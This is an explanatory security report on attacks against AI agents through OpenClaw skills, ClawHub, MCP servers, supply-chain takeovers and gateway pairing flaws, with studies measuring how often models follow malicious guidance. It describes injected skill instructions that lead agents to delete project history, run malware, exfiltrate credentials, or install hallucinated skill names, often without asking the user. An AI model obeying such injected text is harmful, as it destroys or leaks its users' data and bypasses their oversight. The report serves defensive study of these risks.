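Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found two skills on ClawHub in 2026 that made money by misdirecting agents. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It instructed the agent to first download a list of about 60 products from the developer's server, and to always give users the links that earned a commission. The developer could change the advice at any time by editing the list. Comparison websites also earn commissions, but money-radar's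 links reached users as recommendations from their own agent.

The other skill, letssendit, led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator bought the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could then sell it to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Neither scheme needed a virus or a flaw in OpenClaw.

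A skill's script can do damage while the skill appears to work. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks built a skill that converted images to GIFs. Its script also downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. Li and colleagues explain that the agent received a normal result and no sign that the script had done anything else.

That was a demonstration, but attackers have published similar skills. Koi (2026), a security company, found two on ClawHub that searched the betting site Polymarket. One line, hidden among hundreds of lines of working code, gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A third skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the attacker OpenClaw's configuration file, which can hold the keys to paid AI services.

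Approval prompts are weak protection against such scripts. If Ruth turned them on, she would see the command that starts the invoice script, but not the code inside it. OpenClaw also has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without approval.

### The false Yahoo Finance skill

An attacker who persuades the user to run the malware doesn't need the agent to run any code. Suwansathit and colleagues analyse a ClawHub skill called yahoofinance, built to do this. Suppose Ruth installs it to track the share prices of some building suppliers.

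1. Ruth finds the skill on ClawHub. It appears to be a tool for looking up financial data, and she installs it.
2. She asks her agent for a share price. The agent opens the skill's instructions, which enter the context window with the standing of her own.
3. According to the instructions, nothing will work without a separate utility whose name resembles OpenClaw's. There are directions for getting it on Windows and on a Mac.
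4. The agent tells Ruth that she needs to install the utility first. She has no particular reason to doubt this, since her own agent is telling her and many real tools need extra software.
5. Ruth follows the directions herself. On Windows, she downloads and opens a program. On a Mac, she copies a command from a webpage into the Terminal application.
6. The attacker's program runs with Ruth's rights on the computer. She still can't look up a share price, because the skill contains no working finance functions.

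OpenClaw's command checks apply only to commands that the agent requests. In step 5 Ruth acts outside the agent, so even the strictest settings would not make the checks apply, and a sandbox around the agent would not help.

Suwansathit and colleagues write that the attack took place "entirely within the LLM context", which is true of the persuasion, but the malware ran on the user's computer. They also didn't measure how often an agent would pass on the request without a warning. A cautious model might tell Ruth that the download looks suspicious. But the attacker doesn't depend entirely on the model, because people can also read the false requirement on the skill's page and follow it without asking an agent.

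VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes another fake Yahoo Finance skill, from a different ClawHub account, that used the same trick. No antivirus engine flagged the file, which contained almost no code. The harmful part was an ordinary-looking set-up instruction.

### ClawHavoc

Both Yahoo Finance skills came from accounts that took part in ClawHavoc, a campaign that filled ClawHub with malicious skills in early 2026. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited the whole registry with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. Koi then named the campaign, and it published the results on 1 February. Four days later, the Chinese security company Antiy published a much higher figure.

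| Date | Who counted | What the count covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | Koi | The 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit | 341, of which 335 came from the main campaign |
| 5 February 2026 | Antiy | Every package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those since removed | At least 1,184 |
| 16 February 2026 | Koi | A registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills | 824 |

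Koi audited the registry as it stood, while Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* also counts packages that were no longer in it, so the first two figures don't show that the number of malicious skills more than tripled in four days. The difference in method probably also explains why Antiy's figure is higher than the one Koi gave eleven days later. The figure of 335 that Jin and colleagues report is Koi's count for the main campaign, not for all malicious skills on ClawHub.

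Antiy traced the 1,184 packages to twelve accounts. One of them, hightower6eu, published 677 and another published 390, together 90% of the total. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and the mass uploads began on 31 January, when seven accounts published 386 skills.

Most of the skills used a false requirement like the one in the Yahoo Finance skill. Many offered tools for cryptocurrency traders. Others promised YouTube summaries, automatic updates, or connections to Gmail and Google Drive, which are more relevant to a practice like Ruth's. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Antiy CERT found that the documentation, probably written by AI, often ran to 500 or 700 lines, with the harmful step in a section on prerequisites or set-up.

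On a Mac, the download was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It can collect system and browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram conversations, documents, and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Windows version could also record what the user typed. Neither report establishes how much the attackers took or from how many people. Antiy found 60 packages from a single account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. The number of victims could be much lower, because downloading a skill did no harm until someone carried out the false set-up step.

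Renting the malware was probably the attackers' main expense, since publishing on ClawHub cost almost nothing. A developer needed a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub did not verify who owned the account or limit it to a few skills, so an attacker could upload hundreds of near-copies and needed only a few to attract users. The minimum account age is now 14 days, which makes an attacker wait another week but adds little to the cost.

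The campaign's method stayed in use after its accounts were gone. According to Unit 42, on 17 May 2026 someone published two skills for users of the trading site TradingView, both with the same kind of false requirement. The server and the malware were new.

A later study suggests that malicious skills have become a smaller share of a much larger registry. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. The two studies used different methods, however, and the later one may have missed some malicious skills because it manually reviewed only the 2,473 that its software had flagged. A few publishers again accounted for most of the confirmed malicious skills.

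### Guidance added when the agent starts

Anyone who reads a skill carefully can see a false requirement, but *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the malicious text looks like sensible advice and has no effect until the user makes a suitable request.

OpenClaw lets a skill register a hook, a piece of code that runs at a set point in the agent's work. One hook runs when the agent starts, before the user has asked for anything, and can add guidance files to the context window. This is a legitimate feature, and Liu and colleagues found 134 popular ClawHub skills that used hooks, including one with 221,000 downloads that adjusts the agent's behaviour to suit its user.

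In the main example, a programmer installs a skill for tidying up a workspace. The skill's guidance describes a project's version history as temporary data that people routinely delete to save space. Later, the programmer asks the agent to free up disk space. The request doesn't specify what to delete, so the model uses the guidance in its context and deletes the folders that hold the history of every change to the code.

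The attack works because people leave details out of their requests and expect the agent to fill them in. The attacker supplies those details in advance, presents them as recognised good practice and adds that an efficient agent doesn't ask for confirmation before doing routine work. Liu and colleagues call this "guidance injection", a term that *ASTELD* uses more broadly.

The researchers tested 26 malicious skills on a version of OpenClaw from March 2026, using its default settings. The test computer contained the files of an invented programmer, including projects, private notes and fake credentials. Ten skills were designed to make the agent do something harmful, such as collecting passwords during a "backup". Eight were designed to make it recommend something unsafe, and the other eight only added advertising or similar material to its answers. They wrote two vague but natural requests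 for each skill and ran each request with six models, for a total of 312 runs.

The attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable model and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant. In most of the successful attacks, the agent acted without asking the user to confirm.

These figures combine very different outcomes, so an advert at the end of a weather report counts as a success just as stolen credentials do. Each skill had only two attempts per model. Liu and colleagues also ran the requests without any malicious guidance, but only on a DeepSeek model, which sometimes produced the targeted result anyway. For lasting changes to the computer, the rate without guidance was 0.5, which they describe as low although it appears to mean half of the attempts. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 89% over 78 requests, but 26 skills with two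 requests each would make 52.

The experiment is still good evidence that advice can work as an attack, and that models differ considerably in how likely they are to follow it. Attackers had already tried something similar. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reported in February that some skills in circulation changed what an agent would do the next time it started.

### Testing eleven agents with malicious skills

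Liu and colleagues tested one agent with several models. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-source agents with a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find out how often text in a skill could reach an operation that can do damage, such as running a command or changing a file.

The researchers first used software to trace which functions in the agents' source code led to sensitive operations, and found 1,566 possible routes. For each route, a language model wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker, and the researchers installed the skill and started the agent. If the marker appeared in the sensitive operation, such as in a command the agent ran, the skill's author could control that operation. Otherwise, the software revised the skill and tried again. The researchers counted a route as a vulnerability only if the run also produced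 a visible, harmless effect that stood in for real harm, such as writing a test file.

They found 104 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. OpenClaw had the most, at 24. In 49 cases the skill's author could choose a command for the agent to run, in 27 the author could read files, and in 22 the author could change them. Most of the rest let the author direct the agent's network requests. Writing and revising the skills cost $2.19 in model usage, not counting the cost of running the agents.

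The main tests let the agents act without asking for approval. Eight of the eleven agents had approval controls that an operator could configure, and these eight accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. With the controls at their strictest usable setting, 31 of the 89 attacks still worked, either because the agent took a route through the code that did not check the controls or because the rules did not cover the operation.

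To test whether it mattered that the text came from a skill, Wang and colleagues also removed each skill's header and pasted the rest into an ordinary message to the agent. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way, and for OpenClaw only 1 of 24. When the attacks failed, the agents had taken a different route or filled in the details of the operation differently, rather than refusing. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents treat an installed skill as the procedure for the task, so its contents influence them more than the same words in a message.

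That explanation fits OpenClaw's system prompt, which instructs the model to open a matching skill and follow it. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The skills had evolved until they worked, and Wang and colleagues took the skill results from those successful runs, so some of the attacks might have failed a second time even as skills. Some routes may also pass through code that runs only when the agent loads a skill, and no message could reach that code.

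To see whether real skills use the same routes, the researchers installed 633 skills from ClawHub and other sources on the agents that could run them. About a quarter of the 2,963 skill-agent combinations used those routes. Useful skills often need to run commands, so this doesn't make them malicious. But an attacker could start from a skill that people already find useful. Small edits to 15 of the skills were enough to produce complete attacks.

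OpenClaw's maintainers would not accept many of the 104 findings as vulnerabilities, because their policy treats installed plugins as trusted code. In Wang and colleagues' most detailed example, the user asks OpenClaw to use a skill and follow its instructions, and the agent runs a command it finds in them. Although the software arguably did what the user requested, Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because nobody checked the command, the user never agreed to it, and by the time it ran OpenClaw had no record that it came from a stranger. Their point about the missing record is the most useful, because without that record an approval rule can't treat a command from a skill differently from one the user asked for.

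### Malicious tool servers

Developers can also extend an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server provides the agent with a set of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. The tool descriptions and the server's responses both enter the agent's context window.

The developer of a malicious server can therefore show the model text both before and after it uses a tool. Suppose Ruth connected a server that looks up planning applications. In the tool's description, the developer could write that every search must include the client's recent emails, supposedly to improve the match. If the model complied, it would send the emails to the developer as part of a correctly formatted request. The developer could instead put an instruction in the search results, where it would work like an instruction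 in a webpage.

Li and colleagues consider MCP somewhat safer than skills in this respect, because the model calls named operations with defined inputs instead of following a free-form procedure. Some applications also ask the user to confirm each call. The defined format limits what the model can send to the server, but it does much less to limit what the developer can write to the model, because descriptions and many results are still ordinary language.

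The harm a server can do also depends on where it runs. A server on the developer's computer can't open Ruth's files and receives only what the agent sends it. If Ruth installs the server on the office desktop, it is a program with access to that computer and, like a skill's script, can do harm without fooling the model.

Attackers could once get such a program running in Claude Code without the user's approval. In February 2026 the security company Check Point described a flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in how Claude Code handled the settings stored with a software project. An attacker could publish a project whose settings marked every MCP server as already approved, and Claude Code would start the attacker's server when a programmer opened the project. The same CVE also covered a related way to run commands at start-up. It had a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version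 1.0.111.

Li and colleagues class this as an error in one product, because an agent that asks before applying a project's settings can still follow the standard. The fix again lets users decide whether to start a server. It can't protect someone who approves a malicious server because its description makes it look useful, as Ruth did with the Yahoo Finance skill.

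## How malicious skills pass registry checks and reach users

When ClawHavoc began, a publisher on ClawHub needed little more than a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub now also runs three scanners and a model-based review. A malicious skill has to pass these checks, and then Ruth or her agent has to pick it from tens of thousands of others.

### From publication to update

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe most of the route a skill takes. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they know the system well but are also studying their own tools.

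1. The developer signs in with a GitHub account at least 14 days old and uploads the skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. A static scanner searches the text and code for known dangerous patterns. VirusTotal passes the files to about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model, assesses what the instructions would let an agent do.
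3. A language model reviews the scanners' results, along with information about the skill's origin and moderation history. This step, called ClawScan, produces a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
4. The skill appears in the catalogue, where download counts and moderators' badges can help it stand out.
5. A user installs the skill, or asks an agent to find and install it.
6. The developer publishes updates, which ClawHub can scan again. If the skill links to a webpage, the developer can change that page without publishing anything.

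OpenClaw rates the controls in its threat model and lists some of their gaps.

| Control | OpenClaw's rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Medium | An attacker can wait two weeks |
| Static scan | Medium to high | New ways of disguising code can get past it |
| Model-based review | Medium to high | The people running the registry must have enabled it |
| VirusTotal | High when enabled | It needs an access key, and mainly recognises known malware |
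| Moderators and user reports | Medium | Someone has to notice the problem |
| Compulsory SKILL.md | Low | The file only provides information |

ClawHub also limits a skill's size to 50 MB and cleans up file paths. OpenClaw rates both measures as highly effective, but they prevent only narrow technical problems, not harmful instructions. In the same document, OpenClaw rates evasion of moderation as highly likely.

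### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or just over half. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, only one scanner raised a flag. All three flagged the same 468 skills, which is 1.3% of the flagged skills and 0.69% of the whole set.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "clean" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
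|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 6.8% |

The words "clean" and "malicious" in the table refer to ClawScan's verdicts.

Much of the disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which produced 91% of the flags that no other scanner shared. But the other two scanners, VirusTotal and the static scanner, also rarely agree. Each flagged around 5,000 skills, but only 6.5% of the skills flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both.

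The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. Antivirus engines look for malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector warns about broad permissions and sensitive data, which legitimate skills often need. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 and a clean verdict from ClawScan. The skill needs access to the user's account to copy the notes, and it discloses this.

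A trustworthy developer's skill can also get a worse verdict. ClawScan marked a well-known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku TV devices as suspicious. The skill did what it claimed, but it also accepted commands through Telegram without clearly explaining this or limiting who could send them.

No simple rule for combining the scanners works well. If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would catch at most 14 of the 206 that ClawScan labeled malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only that many. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove more than half the registry, including about 15,000 skills with a clean verdict. It would still miss 50 of the 206, which ClawScan identified from other information.

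These comparisons don't measure accuracy, because ClawScan's verdicts are automated and take the scanners' results into account. VirusTotal's 72.8% could be high partly because ClawScan gives weight to VirusTotal's results. The "malicious" label also covers some skills that break the registry's rules without harming the person who installs them, such as one that advertised ways around websites' bot detection. Koc and colleagues plan to have people label a sample, concentrating on the disputed cases.

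### Why most flagged skills can be harmless

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a registry has 56,000 skills, 1% of them malicious. A scanner detects 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 504 | 2,772 | 3,276 |
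| Not flagged | 56 | 52,668 | 52,724 |
| Total | 560 | 55,440 | 56,000 |

Only 504 (about 15%) of the 3,276 flagged skills are malicious. A moderator who deleted every flagged skill would remove more than five harmless skills for each malicious one and still miss 56 malicious ones.

The 1% in this example is realistic. *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed just under 1% of ClawHub skills as malicious, and Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* found 76 malicious skills among 3,984 from several marketplaces, or 1.9%. At Snyk's rate, about 26% of the flagged skills would be malicious. With a false alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, about 48% of the flagged skills would be malicious, even if only 1% of all skills were.

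VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills on ClawHub, and ClawScan called 150 of them (about 3%) malicious. Many of the others had a suspicious verdict, so they were not necessarily false alarms. Still, the low share may help explain why a registry can't delete everything a scanner flags, and why users may learn to ignore warnings.

### Popularity as a sign of trust

A user who can't judge skills by their code may choose the one with the most downloads. But a download counter records requests for a file, so one person can inflate the count by making thousands of them. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a demonstration skill on ClawHub and inflated its count to more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.

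An attacker can also make a malicious skill look popular by adding it to a repository that already has many stars. In June 2026, the security company AIR tested this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a webpage with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The skill was accepted after a few days, and anyone who viewed it there saw the repository's stars, even though none had been given for AIR's skill.

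AIR then bought an Instagram advert aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. The advert took people straight to the skill, so the skill didn't need to rank highly in any registry.

### A link that changed after the scan

AIR's skill passed every scanner the company tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh, Vercel's public skill registry. The attack depended on a webpage outside the skill, and the skill's own files contained no malicious code.

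1. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address. The address looked like Google's, but AIR owned it.
2. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. The scanners saw a harmless skill with a plausible link.
3. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.
4. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used the addresses to count the agents it had reached.

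In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found the skill still in the public repository in September. Its instructions told the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative and to handle the installation without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest developer could write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know Google's real address to notice.

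AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No one else has confirmed either claim, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The evidence for its method is much stronger. Hoppe could inspect the submission, its review and the file on GitHub. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits had also got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

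Checking the linked page during review would not have helped, because the page was genuine at the time. A registry would have to keep checking it, and a malicious server could still show the registry one page and agents another. The safer option for a developer is to put the installation instructions inside the skill, where any change requires a new version.

### Clean copies that later became malicious

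Attackers used similar timing in July 2026. They copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including Paperclip's own skills, under an organisation name that closely resembled the real one. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills, still harmless, begin to gather installs on skills.sh |
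| 6 July | The attackers add malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | They add a malicious set-up guide to the skills; the family is among the day's top trending skills |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices that the skills are trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report |

The set-up guide contained a command for the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords, access keys and other credentials. A reviewer could easily miss this command because the main skill files described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to the guide only if Paperclip needed to be installed or started. Some skills also directed the agent to another skill in the family, so a file could lead to the malicious command without containing it.

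Agent developers encourage putting some of a skill's content in files other than SKILL.md because it keeps the model's context short. But a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md sees only part of what the agent may read. Attackers were still exploiting gaps in review in October 2026, when VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, an analysis of 35,878 skills.

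The counters for the Paperclip family showed more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not the number of victims. The total combines several related skills, so one person could account for many installs. It also includes installs from before 11 July and installs by people whose agents never opened the set-up guide. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for agents, though the company itself warns against reading too much into the total.

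The attackers also published two related packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, which other researchers caught independently. Amazon Inspector, an automated security service, and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first, which was discovered in under two hours. Mańkowski also reported the second, which was discovered within an hour. The malicious skills, by contrast, lasted three weeks. They were probably harder for ordinary malware scanners to recognise because they contained instructions for fetching the credential-stealing code, while the PyPI packages contained the code itself.

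Zenity (2026) announced at the Black Hat security conference in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. One had more than 250,000 installs, was among a registry's 150 most popular skills and had gone undetected for several months. More than 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run files from an attacker's server.

Zenity found them by running skills instead of only reading their text. Its service, AI Total, gives a skill to a live agent in a sandbox with fake credentials, then records which files the agent opens and which servers it contacts. This can reveal a harmful set-up guide that a text scanner misses. Koc and colleagues consider this kind of test the most accurate but too expensive to apply easily to a whole registry. It also shares the timing problem of other reviews. A sandbox test of AIR's skill in its first days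 would have recorded an agent reading Google's genuine documentation.

### Skill names that models invent

Users often ask an agent to install a skill without giving its full name. The agent has to work out the name and can make up a plausible one. If an attacker has already registered the made-up name, the agent installs the attacker's skill.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, published in July 2026, describes an attack it calls "HalluSquatting", from hallucination and squatting. The attacker repeatedly asks a model to install a popular skill and records the wrong names it gives. These tend to be the same few names, and different models often invent the same ones. The attacker registers the most common wrong name and waits for a model to install it. The attacker doesn't need to message anyone, buy adverts or compete with the real skill in the rankings.

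The researchers found that, for some combinations of skill and model, every installation request produced an invented name. They then tested the whole attack on OpenClaw ten times per model.

| Model in OpenClaw | Attempts that fetched the attacker's skill | Attempts that ended with the attacker's code running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
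| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two similar agents, ran the code in all ten attempts with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also asked coding agents to copy popular software projects from GitHub, and attacks succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts. A GitHub address includes the owner's name, which users often leave out. For recent trending projects, models got the owner wrong 92% of the time.

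Ten attempts are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the names used in the attack were chosen because models were likely to produce them. The results therefore show what can happen with a vulnerable name, not how often an ordinary installation goes wrong. Newer models may make different mistakes, but the attack doesn't depend on a particular model, and an attacker can repeat the search for wrong names for each new model.

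Wrong names can also come from documentation. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found references to unclaimed names in the llms.txt files of 120 domains. Website owners write these files to help language models use their sites. An agent that follows such a file correctly could install whatever an attacker has since published under one of those names.

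A scanner offers limited help here, because the attacker's skill can be as well disguised as any other malicious skill. The agent could instead search the registry, show Ruth the matching skills and their publishers, and wait for her to choose. She would still have to recognise the right publisher, but she would at least see that the agent had been guessing.

### When attackers take over a trusted name

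An attacker can take over an established project instead of imitating one. On 31 March 2026, someone used a maintainer's compromised account to publish two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Installing either version also installed another package, which put a remote-control program on the user's computer. The malicious versions stayed on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, for about three hours.

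A skill's script can depend on Axios, which is not itself a skill. If Ruth's invoice skill had installed the latest version of Axios during those hours, it could have put the malware on her office computer, even though the skill's developer had done nothing wrong and ClawHub's earlier scan of the skill was accurate.

Attackers can also take over the repository that a skill comes from. Users then keep the skill they chose, but the attacker controls its updates. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions an earlier project on the hijacking of 925 skills in this way and puts the number of affected agents at 134,000, though both figures are again AIR's own.

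### What signatures, pinned versions and verified publishers prove

Three measures would make such changes harder to hide. A developer can sign a skill with a private key, and the agent can check the signature before installing the skill. An operator can pin a skill to one exact version and refuse later ones. A registry can verify publishers by confirming who controls their accounts.

| Measure | What it proves | What it leaves open |
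|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key signed exactly these files | Whether the signer is honest, and whether someone stole the key |
| Pinned version | The files are the ones the operator selected | Whether those files were safe, and what they download later |
| Verified publisher | The account belonged to a particular person or organisation when the registry checked | Whether that publisher's skill is safe, and who controls the account now |

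None of these measures would have stopped AIR's attack on its own. The skill's files never changed, so its signature would have stayed valid and a pinned version would have contained the same dangerous link. For the fake Paperclip skills, pinning the 5 July copy would have kept out the set-up guide added six days later. Publisher verification could have shown that the copy didn't come from Paperclip, if users had checked.

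The Axios attack reverses this. The project's identity was genuine, so a verified name would have falsely reassured people. Pinning to an earlier version would have protected them, but pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone reviews and selects a new version.

A plugin is a package that can contain skills and other extensions. Programmers usually pin it to a commit, a saved state of its code with a unique identifier, but the pin works only if the agent enforces it. In September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the right commit but didn't check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin appeared intact. AIR says a marketplace can't fully fix this, so users have to update the agent.

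ClawHub had not yet introduced signing when Koc and colleagues described its checks in June 2026. OpenClaw's threat model still lists signed updates and version pinning as medium-term recommendations, because the threat they address is rated unlikely, though high in impact. The Paperclip campaign is a good reason to raise the likelihood rating, even though it took place on another registry.

Ruth can get some of the same protection by keeping her own copies of both skills and updating them only after she has read the changes. She could write her own task-list skill, since it is only a page or two of instructions. The invoice skill is harder because someone also has to read its script, check what it downloads and pin those packages.

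## Attackers who pose as a trusted device

A malicious skill needs someone to install it, whereas an attacker who poses as Ruth's phone has to get past the gateway's checks on connecting devices.

### What a genuine device has to prove

When Ruth's phone connects as a node, it and the gateway first exchange messages in a step called a handshake. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake* describes the messages, and *Gateway protocol auth* explains the keys and credentials.

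1. The gateway sends a nonce, a value that it uses for only one connection. The phone has to sign it. An attacker who recorded yesterday's handshake can't replay it, because today's nonce is different.
2. The phone states its role and what it wants to do. A node lists the commands it offers, such as taking a photo. An operator client, such as the control page or the command-line tool, asks for scopes, which are permissions to do things like read data, approve devices or administer the gateway. The gateway should treat all of this as a request and compare it with its own records, so that a device can't get a permission just by asking.
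3. The phone signs the nonce, its role, its scopes and its credential with a private key. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. The phone's device ID is a fingerprint of that public key, so an attacker who copies the ID but has a different key fails the check.
4. The phone presents a credential. This can be the gateway's shared secret, a token from an earlier connection or, for a new device, a short-lived setup token. A stranger can generate a valid key but shouldn't have any of these.
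5. If the device is new, someone has to approve it. The signature proves only that the device holds a particular key, so Ruth has to confirm that the key belongs to her phone.
6. The gateway issues a device token, which the phone stores for next time. The token works for one device in one role, with the permissions that Ruth approved.

The phone sends its role, signature and credential in a single message, and the gateway's code has to check each of them separately.

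A node needs a second approval, for the commands it offers. Before version 2026.3.31, some nodes could offer commands as soon as the operator had approved the device. Now the gateway blocks a new node's commands until the second approval. If the node later offers more commands, those need another approval.

### One secret for everyone, or a key for each device

The shared secret is a single token or password that any client can use. It proves that a client knows the secret, but not which device the client is. If one of Ruth's employees copied the secret from her laptop, the gateway couldn't tell the employee's computer from hers. To shut the employee out, she would have to change the secret on every device that uses it.

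Each device has its own private key. Ruth's phone sends signatures made with its key but never the key itself, so someone who reads the messages can't impersonate the phone later. If she loses the phone, she can remove it without disconnecting her other devices.

The shared secret also gives its holder more power than a device token does. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, anyone who connects with the secret counts as a trusted operator of that gateway, while a device token carries only the permissions someone approved for that device.

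A device token is still worth stealing, although the thief should also need the device's private key, since connections normally have to include a fresh signature. Malware that can read the token on a computer can often read the key too. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk of token theft as high because it stores tokens unencrypted on disk. Phones that pair with a setup code also get a second token, which lets the phone's app act as an operator. With that token, the app can read data, send requests and handle approvals, but it can't approve new devices or administer the gateway. An attacker who copied everything from Ruth's phone could therefore do much more than return false notifications.

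### When the gateway approves a device by itself

The approval step doesn't always involve a person. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes several exceptions.

By default, the gateway silently approves a device that connects from the same computer. The reasoning is that someone who can run programs there under the operator's account can already read the shared secret. This doesn't hold when several people use the computer, and operators of shared computers can turn silent approval off. The gateway also doesn't silently approve a connection whose headers show that a proxy forwarded it, because the real client could be anywhere.

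Another exception covers computers on a private network. The gateway logs in to the new computer over SSH and reads the device ID and public key from OpenClaw there. It approves the device only if both match the request. This check is fairly strong because an attacker can't pass it just by being on the same network. A weaker alternative approves any new node from a listed range of addresses, but it is off by default and approves only the device, not its commands.

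Operators can also create a setup link, which works once and expires after ten minutes. If an administrator created the link, the gateway approves both the device and the first set of commands the device offers, which can include running programs. The link doesn't identify the device it was meant for, so if Ruth pasted one into the contractors' Slack channel, the first person to use it would get a trusted device. Cancelling the link afterwards wouldn't remove that device.

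### Four failed checks

In February 2026 OpenClaw's developers fixed four flaws that let a client get past part of the handshake. Each has a public identifier starting with CVE or, in GitHub's database, GHSA. The scores come from CVSS, a standard formula that rates severity from 0 to 10. Two versions are in use, and they can give the same flaw different scores.

| Flaw | Access the attacker needed | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Fixed in |
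|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28472 | A connection that Tailscale had authorised | 8.1 or 9.8 | 9.2 | 2026.2.2 |
| CVE-2026-32001 | The shared secret | 5.4 | 5.3 | 2026.2.22 |
| CVE-2026-32057 | A login through a trusted proxy | 7.1 | 6.0 | 2026.2.25 |
| GHSA-r65x-2hqr-j5hf | A paired device on the trusted network | 8.0 | 8.6 | 2026.2.26 |

CVE-2026-28472 came from an exception that let clients with the shared secret connect without a device identity. According to Miggo's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459*, the code checked only that the client had sent a token, not that the token was correct. The gateway would usually still have rejected a wrong token, but operators can also set it to accept connections authorised by Tailscale, a service that links devices in a private network. An attacker on that network could skip the identity check by sending a made-up token, and the gateway would then accept the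 connection because Tailscale had authorised it.

Depending on the version and settings, the attacker could gain operator access. The fix lets a client skip the identity check only after the gateway has validated the shared secret. The maintainers note that the flaw gives an attacker nothing if everyone who can reach the gateway is already trusted. The flaw could have affected Ruth if she used Tailscale and had let a contractor onto the network to reach a shared printer.

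The two CVSS 3.1 scores for this flaw differ only because they rate the attack's complexity differently. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) carries a score of 8.1 from the security company VulnCheck, which rated the complexity as high. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates it as low and gives a score of 9.8. The lower score is probably the better guide for most operators, since the attack depended on a particular setting. MITRE's record also includes a March 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation.

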